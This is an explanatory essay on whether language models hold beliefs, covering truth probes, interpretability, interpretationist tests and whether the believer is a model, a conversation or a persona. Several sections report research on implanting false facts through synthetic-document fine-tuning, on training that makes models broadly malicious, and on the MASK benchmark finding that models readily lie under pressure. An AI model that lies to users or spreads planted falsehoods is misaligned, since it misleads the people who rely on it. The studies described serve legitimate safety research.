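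Most of the models that people talk to have had further training after pre-training. Often, people rate the model's answers and a program adjusts the weights to produce answers like the ones they rated highly. If the raters reward truthfulness, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for, and then some of those states may be beliefs. A camera that kept the model's states responsive to its surroundings might have the same effect, and so might pre-training on text selected because it was true. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters reward what they believe to be true, and that a camera shows only how things look. They point out that similar worries arise about human perception, but they don't pursue the matter further.

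Herrmann and Levinstein are wary of inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, but we still track the truth about many things, because doing so was useful. They are responding to the claim that models don't track the truth at all. Hofweber and colleagues don't make that claim, but the point raises a problem for their view too. If a state's standard of correctness comes from whatever process shaped it, then human beliefs are supposed to help us reproduce, and a false belief that did so would not be defective. One could reply that a state's function may be to be true even if it exists because true states were useful, just as a heart's function is to pump blood even though hearts exist because they helped animals reproduce. But then some states of a pre-trained model might also have the function of being true. Chalmers similarly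 suggests that predicting text as well as possible may require mostly true beliefs, so training may imperfectly reward truth even when nobody intends it to.

The argument also makes belief depend on a model's history. Hofweber and colleagues say that training on text chosen for its truth could give a model beliefs, but training on text that merely happened to be true could not. Two models might then have the same weights and give the same answers, though only one believed that Paris is the capital of France. In terms of the Field–Fodor analysis, the two models could have similar tokens with the same content, but only one would stand in the belief relation to its token. Nobody could discover this difference by examining the models or talking to them. That doesn't refute the argument, but it makes truth as a standard a poor guide for anyone trying to work out what a model believes from the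 model alone.

### From an active concept to an attitude

Researchers who look inside a model usually find something less than a belief. One tool they use is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce a model's activations at one layer through a much wider middle layer, in which only a few units can be active at once. In 2024, researchers used one with 34 million such units on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's language model. About 100 of the units were active at any time, and just under half of the 34 million seemed to have an interpretable meaning, though Claude itself generated the interpretations. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in Claude, its responses kept returning to the bridge.

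According to Chalmers, discoveries like this one mostly concern concepts, and a concept falls short of a belief in two ways. The first is that a concept isn't a proposition. Nobody can believe *Golden Gate Bridge*, because it can't be true or false. Concepts have to combine to form a proposition, and knowing which concepts are active doesn't tell us how they combine. If *kill* and *humans* are active in a model, it could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

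A model can have different attitudes to the same proposition. If a bank's model represents that members of some group are often refused loans, it might believe this, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might include the goal of winning and the judgement, with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win.

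Researchers have made some progress with the first problem. The probe that decoded Greg's home in Italy from a model's activations consisted of several probes. One finds names and another finds countries. A third pairs each name with its country, which is possible because the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" have matching values in one part of the activation space. This method works for short, artificial texts about a few people.

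The second problem is harder for probes, because to train one, researchers need examples for which they already know the right answer. They know where Greg lives because they wrote the text, but they have no independent record of a model's goals or suppositions.

A thought log also could not list everything a model believes. A system that believes one proposition arguably also believes that either it or some other proposition is true, and there are infinitely many others. The same problem arises for Cynthia's beliefs about the beer in her fridge. Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, or only the most important ones. The log would then be closer to a list of the tokens a model is using, and how it is using each, than to an inventory of its belief states.

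Chalmers proposes to avoid the question of whether models have minds by speaking of "generalised" propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat can have these, because it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This approach is sensible for engineers. But a thermostat doesn't believe anything in the ordinary sense, so finding a generalised attitude in a language model wouldn't settle whether the model has ordinary beliefs.

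### Four conditions on a representation of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein ask more specifically whether a model internally marks sentences as true or false and uses these marks, together with other information, to work out its output. The marks would resemble the coloured tags that Gilbert's librarians put on books. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model partly because its behaviour is limited evidence of belief. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets, for example, but a model can't collect its winnings. However, researchers can read and alter every number in a model, which nobody can do with a person.

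They set four conditions for a representation to count as belief-like. Each is a matter of degree.

| Condition | What it requires | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On settled questions, most truths have the mark for "true" and most falsehoods the mark for "false" | Compare the marks with the facts for sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" |
| Coherence | The marks are consistent, survive rewording, and extend to combinations of sentences | See whether "The cup is to the right of the dog" has the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup" |
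| Uniformity | The model marks truth in the same way whatever the subject | Train a probe on sentences about cities and try it on sentences about plants |
| Use | The marks help determine the model's output, as beliefs would | Change a mark from "true" to "false" and see whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way |

Herrmann and Levinstein include accuracy as a condition, even though people have plenty of false beliefs, because we attribute beliefs to models to explain why they do so well, and false beliefs would not explain that. Researchers also need a starting point. Someone learning to understand a speaker of an unknown language starts with simple matters, such as whether it is raining, rather than monetary policy, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them. Once researchers can read a model's true beliefs, they can use the same method to look for false ones.

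Researchers can check a probe's accuracy only on statements whose truth is settled, so they can't use "String theory is the correct framework for understanding quantum gravity". Among settled statements, the true ones are nearly always the ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe. A probe could therefore be accurate on every test sentence and still be detecting one of these other properties.

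Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one of them, so a model should not mark both as false. It's unclear whether we should expect a model to be consistent, though. Hofweber and colleagues point out that people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, while a model learns from text, which contains many. They think pre-training alone gives a model no reason to be consistent, but training for truthfulness does. Coherence alone also can't identify a model's beliefs, because a representation of what most Westerners believe would be fairly coherent too.

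Uniformity is the least convincing of the four conditions on belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that models seemed to mark truth differently even for closely related sentences, such as positive and negative statements about cities. If so, the models did badly on uniformity. But a person whose brain used one code for geography and another for arithmetic would still have beliefs just as the rest of us do. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the condition is pragmatic. If a model marks truth the same way everywhere, researchers can read its beliefs on subjects where they don't already know the answer. They also allow that a model that tracked truth piecemeal, with no single representation of it, would have beliefs in some sense.

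To illustrate what it means for a model to use a representation of truth, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine someone asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out in the rain. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model recommends the newspaper. That would be evidence that the model had been relying on this representation. In practice, it is often hard to say how such a change should affect a model's behavior, because true beliefs would help both a model whose goal is to inform us and one whose goal is to deceive us, but the two would behave very differently.

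Accuracy and uniformity are conditions on the marks, and therefore on tokens, as is the part of coherence that concerns rewording. The rest of coherence applies to all of a model's beliefs together, since a single token can't be consistent or inconsistent by itself. Use is the only condition that concerns the belief relation, which holds between the model and its tokens. A model could meet the other three conditions and believe nothing if its activations perfectly recorded which sentences were true but nothing else in the model depended on that record. It would be like Stich's man before anyone connected the screen in his head to his thinking.

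The four conditions also apply at a single time. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss whether beliefs must be stable but leave the question open. A mark in a model's activations is temporary, so a model could have a standing belief only if its weights produced the mark for "true" again whenever the sentence came up. The belief state could then last for years after any single mark had disappeared.

### Probes for truth

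Researchers were training probes to detect truth before anyone set out these conditions. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones using only a model's activations, and the probes did very well on the test sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. For example, the sets included "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly".

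In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann retested the probes on negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and training method. Random guessing would get about 50%. The probes did this badly even after some training on other negated sentences. Perhaps they had been detecting whether the words in a sentence usually go together, as "Paris" and "capital of France" do in both "Paris is the capital of France" and its negation.

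Collin Burns and colleagues had tried a different method, based on coherence. Their probe looked for a feature of the activations that took opposite values for a sentence and its negation, as truth should, so nobody had to label sentences as true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too, and argued that too many things besides truth fit the same pattern.

These failures show that the probes did not measure belief, but the models may still have had beliefs.

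Later probes have done better. Stewart Slocum, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program, and his colleagues trained probes on 200 true and false answers to general knowledge questions, using activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. They report that the probes also worked well on other sets of simple true and false statements, which is some evidence of uniformity. They wanted to use the probes in a harder test, in which the model had learned something false.

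### Implanting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* (2025), Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried to make models believe falsehoods. They then measured what they call "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in the ordinary way. They used 24 false facts of four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025
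- false but conceivable earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air
- "egregious" falsehoods, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually weakens with the square of the distance).

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. They tried three ways of implanting it. The simplest was to put a persuasive description in the model's context. Another language model wrote 20 such prompts, and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, an editing method similar to ROME. Because AlphaEdit can change only simple associations, the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence claims.

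The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model generated 40,000 documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, written as if the false fact were true. The researchers then trained the model they were studying on these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Of the three methods, only the first leaves the model's weights unchanged.

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks to which the false fact was only indirectly relevant. One false fact was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked for a program to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. They used another language model to classify each answer as consistent with the false fact or the true one.

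The models with a prompt and the models trained on documents generally used the false facts in these tasks, though less so when the facts were egregious. The edited models mostly did not, although ROME had done well on simpler tests. Training on documents also affected answers on distantly related subjects. A model that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars. Another had learned that traders unconsciously favour prices based on the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, it used Fibonacci ratios and cited an imaginary researcher from the documents. The documents were all in English, but the models gave the false answers just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. This suggests that what they had learned was less tied to particular words than ROME's edits seem to be.

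Training on many paraphrases of one description of a fact worked about as well as training on varied documents when the researchers asked about the fact directly, but much less well when they tested its consequences. So a model can answer correctly about a fact without having learned to use it elsewhere, which is roughly the difference between a stored token and a belief state.

The size of the change to the weights seems to matter less. The researchers also tried training that could change a weight matrix only by adding a matrix of the form *ab*ᵀ, as a ROME edit does. This also implanted the facts strongly when training made ten passes through the documents instead of one. So the mathematical form of a change is not enough to determine whether the model now has a belief or just a new answer to one question.

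### Whether the models hold to it

The researchers tested robustness by putting pressure on the models. They told a model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer according to what it actually believed. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the false fact, and had another language model argue against the fact over four turns. Models prompted with the fact often abandoned it. Models trained on documents mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model, though they held less firmly to the egregious facts.

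More time to think made little difference. The researchers implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and encouraged it to look for contradictions. In one case it mentioned that people commonly advise baking cakes at 350°F but still decided on 450°F. No more than about 10% of its written reasoning switched from one side to the other in any group of facts.

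Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted models did not genuinely believe the false facts. They may be right, but giving up a claim under pressure is weak evidence of never having believed it. A woman who has read one article about Roman concrete may believe what it says, though not very firmly, and change her mind as soon as an engineer explains the mistake. The better evidence is that prompted models often returned to their original answers when told to say what they actually believed. This suggests that they were going along with the prompt, much as the robot went along with the assumption in its chemistry exercise. A person can also hold a belief too firmly, and some of the document-trained models' persistence looks more like stubbornness than depth of belief.

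The researchers also tried to make the model treat the false facts as a pretence. First, they warned at the top of every training document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could easily recognise the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Then they trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers.

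Both sets of training text repeated the false fact, but only one led the model to treat it as true. The researchers suggest that the other set changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. If so, they produced something like two attitudes to the same proposition. The result with the warnings also resembles Gilbert's finding that distracted students tended to remember false sentences as true. The resemblance may be superficial, since adjusting a model's weights on thousands of documents is not much like reading a sentence.

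### What the probes found

Slocum and colleagues then applied their truth probes to the implanted facts. In both the prompted and the document-trained models, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false, except when the false fact was egregious. The probes therefore gave similar results for models that held to the false fact under pressure and models that often abandoned it. A classification of "true" can't be enough for a firm belief, and if the prompted models were only going along with the false fact, it isn't enough for belief at all.

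In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any probe could tell implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, and collected 20 more facts that they did not implant. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 facts, tested them on the remaining one, and repeated this for each fact. The probes recognised most of the falsehoods, but for the document-trained model they missed every false event dated after its training data ended and three of the five dated before.

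The researchers caution that a model can represent an implanted fact differently without disbelieving it. They found that one of these probes relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations, which might be a sign of disbelief, and partly on features that respond to how normal a text is. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have been detecting where the model had learned the fact. Kai might similarly remember that the snail fact came from a surprising article and still believe it.

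The results for the most plausible facts are also less impressive than they sound. Slocum and colleagues had chosen recent events that surprised people, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. The model already assigned a high probability to the false versions, in which these events had not happened, before any implanting. More generally, the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer predicted about 60% of the variation in results on most of the tests, and the method works best on falsehoods that already had a high probability.

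### Where implanted facts behave differently

The egregious facts produced the clearest conflicts. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the error in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. A representationalist could say that the model has a token for each law and that different questions activate different tokens. This is how Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain Geraldine's conflicting reactions to her son. But the experiment doesn't show how many tokens the model has, and counting them would not settle what it believes. Chalmers suggests that models whose verdict on a claim depends on how the question is worded are cases of what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. That seems the best description here, since the model resembles a believer in the inverse cube law in some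 respects but not in others.

Implanted facts also came up too often. The model had learned that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, did well in trials and won unanimous approval, neither of which was true. When someone asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesman, the model worked Relyvrio into its advice. Part of having a standing belief is not bringing it up when it isn't relevant. Kai believes that garden snails are hermaphrodites, but doesn't mention it when discussing careers in health policy. The researchers reduced the problem by adding the web pages to the training and by putting a short marker in front of each synthetic document, so that the model learned to bring up the fact mainly after that marker. Even then, their models mentioned the implanted subjects somewhat more than the original model did.

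When the researchers told a model that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the model sometimes named the implanted fact. But it named the fact about as often when they said it had recently learned something *true*. So the model named the fact because the subject came up easily, as Beijing may for Xinyan, and not because the model had identified one of its beliefs as false.

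Most of these results come from Llama 3.3, the model on which Slocum and colleagues developed their method. They found that implanting worked at least as well in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, and very well in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They warn that more capable models may be different.

The results may also depend on what sort of thing a model learns. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes training models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The training changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked about these subjects directly, but not what they did in related tasks. Training on politically liberal or conservative conversations did affect how models behaved in other tasks. The result for synthetic documents seems to conflict with what Slocum and colleagues found about cakes and trading, but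 the two kinds of fact affect action differently. Anyone writing a program for an oven has to set a temperature, and will probably use the one they believe is usual. What someone does about factory farming depends much more on what they want, and a model could come to believe everything in the documents without wanting anything new.

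## Inferring a model's beliefs from behaviour, and deciding whose they are

An interpretationist can say what a language model believes without finding a mark for "true" inside it. Suppose a tourist asks a model to plan a trip to see where the French president lives, and the model suggests a flight to Paris and a hotel near the Élysée Palace. The hypothesis that the model believes Paris is the capital of France and wants to help the tourist predicts these suggestions well. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this approach to ChatGPT in a 2025 manuscript. According to *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman hold that a system has particular beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.

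Behaviour reveals beliefs only in combination with desires. A model that believed the capital was Lyon, and wanted to send the tourist to the wrong city, would also recommend Paris. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) report in *Where is the Mind?* that Goldstein and Lederman assume ChatGPT generally wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that it also pursues whatever goals the prompt gives it. Goldstein and Lederman want an interpretation to be both accurate and simple enough to use. This requirement counts against the Lyon hypothesis, which needs a motive that nothing else in the conversation supports.

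Interpretationists think behaviour is more than good evidence of belief. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, explains the view with an imaginary Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human who can discover exactly what anyone believes and wants. A representationalist can treat the travel plan as evidence of a token in the model, but she may be wrong. For the interpretationist, once the pattern in the model's behaviour is good enough, there is nothing further to discover about whether it has the belief. This view is close to dispositionalism, at least in versions that consider only dispositions to act, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) treats the difference as one of emphasis.

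Most philosophers doubt that interpretable behaviour is enough for belief, so in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if we can suitably interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. Interpretationists define belief this way, but Chalmers doesn't offer this as a theory of belief. He admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. In *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that by this standard even ELIZA, a basic chatbot from the 1960s, has quasi-desires. The complaint is fair if we ask only whether a system has quasi-beliefs, but we can also ask how much of its behaviour they predict, which Smolin and Wilder found a way to measure.

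### One hidden number per case

Smolin, an economist, and Wilder, a computer scientist, gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- profiles of patients from an American health survey, who might have chronic kidney disease
- transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, as one of the innocent players saw them
- descriptions of social-science experiments, in which the average response might be higher in condition A than in condition B.

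For every case, the models answered 16 prompts. Three asked how likely it was that, for example, the patient had kidney disease, with the answer given as a number, one of five ranges, or a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 prompts asked for a decision. One asked only whether to screen the patient, and the rest came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt said to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. The second said that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one. The third offered a bet that would gain four points if the patient was sick and lose one point if not. Anyone who wants the best average result should say yes to all three when the probability is above 20% and no to all three when it is below.

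If a model has a degree of belief that the patient is sick, its 16 answers should fit together. Smolin and Wilder represent the degree of belief by a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1. For each decision prompt, they assume that

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α* + *β* log[*z* / (1 − *z*)],

where *p* is the probability that the model says yes. They estimate *α* and *β* separately for each prompt, and *β* must be positive, so that a model with a higher degree of belief is more likely to say yes.

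The equation is easier to follow in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or ¼. Suppose that for one screening prompt *α* is 2.77 and *β* is 2. The odds that the model recommends screening are then 16 times the square of the odds in *z*. If *z* is 20%, this gives 16 × ¹⁄₁₆ = 1, so the model is equally likely to say yes or no. If *z* is 33.3%, the odds in *z* are ½, which gives 16 × ¼ = 4, or an 80% chance of yes. With a larger *β* and the same tipping point, the model switches from no to yes more sharply:

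| Hidden degree of belief *z* | Chance of "yes" if *β* = 2 | Chance of "yes" if *β* = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 33.3% | 80% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

For the prompt that asks for a numerical probability, they assume that the model's answers vary around *z* itself. They estimate all these settings from one group of patients. For each patient outside that group, they work out *z* from the three answers about probability and use it to predict the 13 decisions, or work it out from the decisions and use it to predict the three answers.

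The test is meaningful only if the equation is this simple. If *z* could relate to the answers in a flexible enough way, one number could encode any behaviour, just as a long enough decimal could encode a novel. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a second hidden number, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

For highly capable models, the predictions put about 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order (a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95), compared with 50% for guessing. They also explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers (R²). The predictions were much less accurate for less capable models, which tended to answer yes more often when *z* was higher, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

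The capable models' answers also remained predictable in new settings. Smolin and Wilder estimated the equation from two of the three ways of framing a decision and applied it to the third. They did the same with the three domains. For the most capable models, the predictions stayed accurate even when both the framing and the domain were new (R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8). Less capable models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say yes to the equivalent prompt about costs or thresholds, but the strongest model showed little sign of this.

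These tests measure whether a model's answers agree with one another, not whether they are right. A model could be badly wrong about kidney disease and still do well on them, although it would fail Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition.

The results are weaker as evidence of belief. A hospital could write a short program that calculates a patient's risk from her age and blood pressure, reports it on request, and compares it with any threshold the user sets. One number would predict all of the program's decisions, but few people would say it believed the patient was sick. An interpretationist can reply that this program does nothing else, whereas the same language models also judge accusations in Werewolf. This range gives some support to the claim that the models have beliefs, though all three domains call for the same sort of decision. The prompts also told the models to write out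 their reasoning before answering, so a capable model may sometimes have written down a probability and compared it with the threshold, much as the hospital's program would.

We also can't infer from *z* what is inside the model, just as a guest can't infer from a hot shower whether the house has a tank. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether a belief must depend on a particular kind of internal state, and they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. *How Beliefs are like Colors* suggests that interpretationism is an attractive account of the attitudes people ordinarily attribute to one another. If that account is right, *z* could be a good measure of the attributed attitude even if no probe ever finds a matching token.

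### A trained model or a conversation

Meng and colleagues could trace information about Seattle to one layer of GPT-2 XL without deciding who, if anyone, believed that the Space Needle was there. But a belief state is always someone's, so to attribute one we have to decide whose it is. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts were separate requests, each with the same patient's profile. If the trained model is the believer, all 16 answers came from one believer. If each conversation has its own believer, they came from 16 different believers and fitted together because those believers had the same weights.

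Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for the believer. The table shows how many believers each candidate implies when two people talk to the same model, when two characters appear in one conversation, and when the company switches models mid-conversation.

| Candidate | Two conversations | Change of character | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The model as it runs in one conversation (a "virtual instance") | 2 | 1 | 2 |
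| The whole conversation, whichever models take part (a "thread") | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A character within one conversation | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A character across all of a model's conversations | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan wrote that a "bare-bones" language model, meaning just its architecture and weights, doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Even a simple question-answering system built on such a model, he wrote, doesn't, properly speaking, have beliefs.

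His reason now looks weak, because a system may need to represent the world in order to predict text about it. The network that learned Othello from lists of moves is an example. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) also argues that beliefs and desires may help explain a model's behaviour even if we can explain it by the model's implementation too. Likewise, a neurologist might explain Kai's remark to the daughter without mentioning snails, but it would still be true that Kai made the remark because Kai believed it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and a different co-author, Levinstein, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act, and so go beyond the question of what a model's basic task is.

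Shanahan repeats his warning in a narrower form in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), where he complains that readers took him to be a reductionist about these systems. He accepts that we can speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity". He is more interested in the system formed when a program repeatedly picks words from the model's predictions and takes turns with a user. His distinction seems right, since weights sitting unused on a disk are much like Hofweber and colleagues' dictionary.

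Chalmers also denies that we are talking to the trained model. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he points out that a model is abstract, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour varies greatly across contexts. If a woman mentions that her daughter's snail is called Gerald, something comes to quasi-believe this, but the trained model does not change.

The hardware is no better a candidate, because a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may process several people's conversations at once. Chalmers concludes that we talk to a thread, a series of instances that each take over the conversation's history from the one before. A thread can be real without having a fixed location. *Are LLMs Persisting Interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world and still reliably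 holds what we put in it.

If threads are the believers, they can share tokens in a way people can't. Kai and the daughter each have their own trace of the snail fact, but two threads on the same chip can use the same weights at the same moment, so a single token in those weights could store the fact for both threads. Chalmers suggests elsewhere that weights encode standing beliefs, which is compatible with his view of threads as long as we don't take the weights to be the believer. It follows that a thread's standing beliefs end when the thread does, even though the weights remain.

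### What lasts through a conversation

Jonathan Birch doubts that a single mind persists through a conversation with a model. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect each step of processing to the next, and that these connections aren't enough. On his view, the character we seem to be talking to is an illusion.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more forward. When a model processes a word, it normally stores some of the resulting activations, and later steps draw on them. For example, when Claude had to follow "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line, it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude began the new line. The feature then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme, as an intention would.

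Birch can answer that the stored activations add no independent connection if the transcript and the weights are enough to rebuild them. When the same model moves to another server, the company usually discards the activations and has the new server rebuild them from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin say that the result is almost identical. The reply to Birch should be that the activations are part of how the earlier text affects the later text, and that a human memory is still a memory even if everything in it could in principle be worked out from other facts.

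Beckmann and Butlin think a change of model is different. The new model can't read the old one's stored activations, so it has to process the whole transcript in its own way. If the switch came after "His hunger", the new model might finish the line with "grew into a lifelong habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that the conversation then contains two minds in succession, and reject Chalmers's threads.

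The argument is only partly convincing, because it relies on two kinds of replacement. The new model uses different tokens, and it probably also has different plans and opinions. Different tokens alone shouldn't matter, since Kai could keep believing the snail fact with a new trace. After a change of model, the new activations presumably still represent the snail's name as Gerald, so we can still say that the thread has believed it throughout. The lost plan for "rabbit" is better evidence of a break, but people also change their plans, and Beckmann and Butlin admit that a new model could in principle recreate very similar states. Whether the changes are enough to make a new believer is probably a matter of degree.

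### Characters as believers

Congdon raises a different problem for threads. If he tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs reverse at once, so he doubts they are a psychological state at all. A thread that describes vaccines as safe in one message and as a plot in the next is hard to interpret as a single believer.

One answer is that the model is only acting, and some evidence supports this. Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a role from a persona, which they define as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again and interpret as a character. They report a 2026 study in which models played historical figures convincingly while the models' internal marks for truth stayed largely the same. Narrow training on harmful tasks, such as writing insecure code, can make a model broadly malicious in unrelated conversations, and the same study found that such training changed the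 marks for truth more widely than role-play did. Another study found that whether a model internally marks a claim as true can depend on the persona. A probe reading of "true" while the helpful assistant is answering may therefore be weak evidence of what another persona in the same model would accept.

There is also some evidence that personas have a simple structure. In one experiment, researchers had three models play 275 characters, such as a librarian, a ghost and a demon, and recorded the average activations for each. In Gemma 2, which had over 4,000 activations at each step, four directions explained 70% of the variation between characters. The main direction in all three models ran from typical assistants to characters like the ghost. But a model that moves along one of these directions doesn't necessarily become someone else. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that their case for separate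 minds would be stronger if personas had natural boundaries.

Beckmann and Butlin's main example is "Aura", Chalmers's name for the kind of character that people say they have met after long conversations and often believe is conscious. They took such a conversation with a model called Qwen 3 32B and left the text unchanged. They altered only the activations that the model had stored from its own earlier replies, moving them about 15% along the direction for the assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the change and a "language model" every time with it. Across 12 other questions, the change lowered the model's average score for resembling Aura from 5.5 to 2.1 out of 9. These are preliminary results from one model, but they show that the stored activations help determine which character answers.

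In another small experiment, the persona seemed inactive while the model processed the user's messages. If a persona is a believer, it would seem to vanish whenever the user sends a message. But it could keep its standing beliefs during that time because the model is ready to return to it, and Beckmann and Butlin favour an answer of this sort.

If Aura gradually replaces the assistant in one conversation, we could say either that one believer has changed or that a new one has arrived. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed drastically in 1848 after an iron rod went through his head. His friends said he was "no longer Gage", but we usually say that the same man survived. Gage kept his memories, and Aura still has access to everything the assistant learned. Aura would know that the snail was called Gerald without anyone having told Aura,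 so it is simpler to say that one believer has known it all along.

The other persona view treats Aura as one mind in every conversation where that character appears. This fits the reaction of someone who loses her account, gets the character to appear again, and feels that she has found the same Aura. But Aura wouldn't remember her, and if two users told it incompatible things about a recent event, the same mind would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because each branch of the mind has had its own experiences. This reply removes the contradiction by assigning each belief to a branch, and if we need to do that, the branch seems a better candidate for the believer than the whole mind.

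### Branching a model's reasoning

Smolin and Wilder tested part of this question experimentally. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases from each domain. Each model reasoned in writing about each case five times, for example about how likely a player was to be a werewolf. After each piece of reasoning, they asked the model for a numerical probability five times, which made 750 answers per domain for each model.

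The piece of reasoning that an answer followed typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers to a single case. If only the weights mattered, it should have made no difference. In a further test with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to predict others. Predictions were better, sometimes much better, when both sets of answers followed the same reasoning, but answers that followed different reasoning usually still had some predictive value.

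The figure of one half is a share of the variation, so it doesn't measure how much the answers varied. Two lines of reasoning could account for half the variation whether they led to estimates of 30% and 32% or of 10% and 90%. The experiment also concerned opinions that a model forms on the spot. Most people would expect answers about the capital of France to vary far less between conversations.

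Smolin and Wilder don't claim to have settled who the believer is, but their results suggest that it is sometimes useful to attribute different beliefs to different conversations with the same model. For an interpretationist, that is a reason to count the conversations as separate believers. We can still say that "the model" believes Paris is the capital of France, if we mean that practically all its conversations do. Similarly, we say that Parisians believe something without supposing that the group is an additional believer.

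### Deciding whether a model has lied

What a model believes matters when testing its honesty. If a model states that a goldfish forgets everything after three seconds, it has made a mistake, but it has lied only if it believes otherwise. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that many supposed tests of honesty measure accuracy instead. On their own test, larger models were more accurate but not more honest, and many leading models readily lied under pressure.

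*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the test as having over 1,500 examples. Researchers use one set of prompts to find out what a model believes and another to pressure it to say something false. They count a statement made under pressure as dishonest if it contradicts the model's belief. Some of the pressure prompts ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and others tempt it to make up statistics or stand by something false it has already said.

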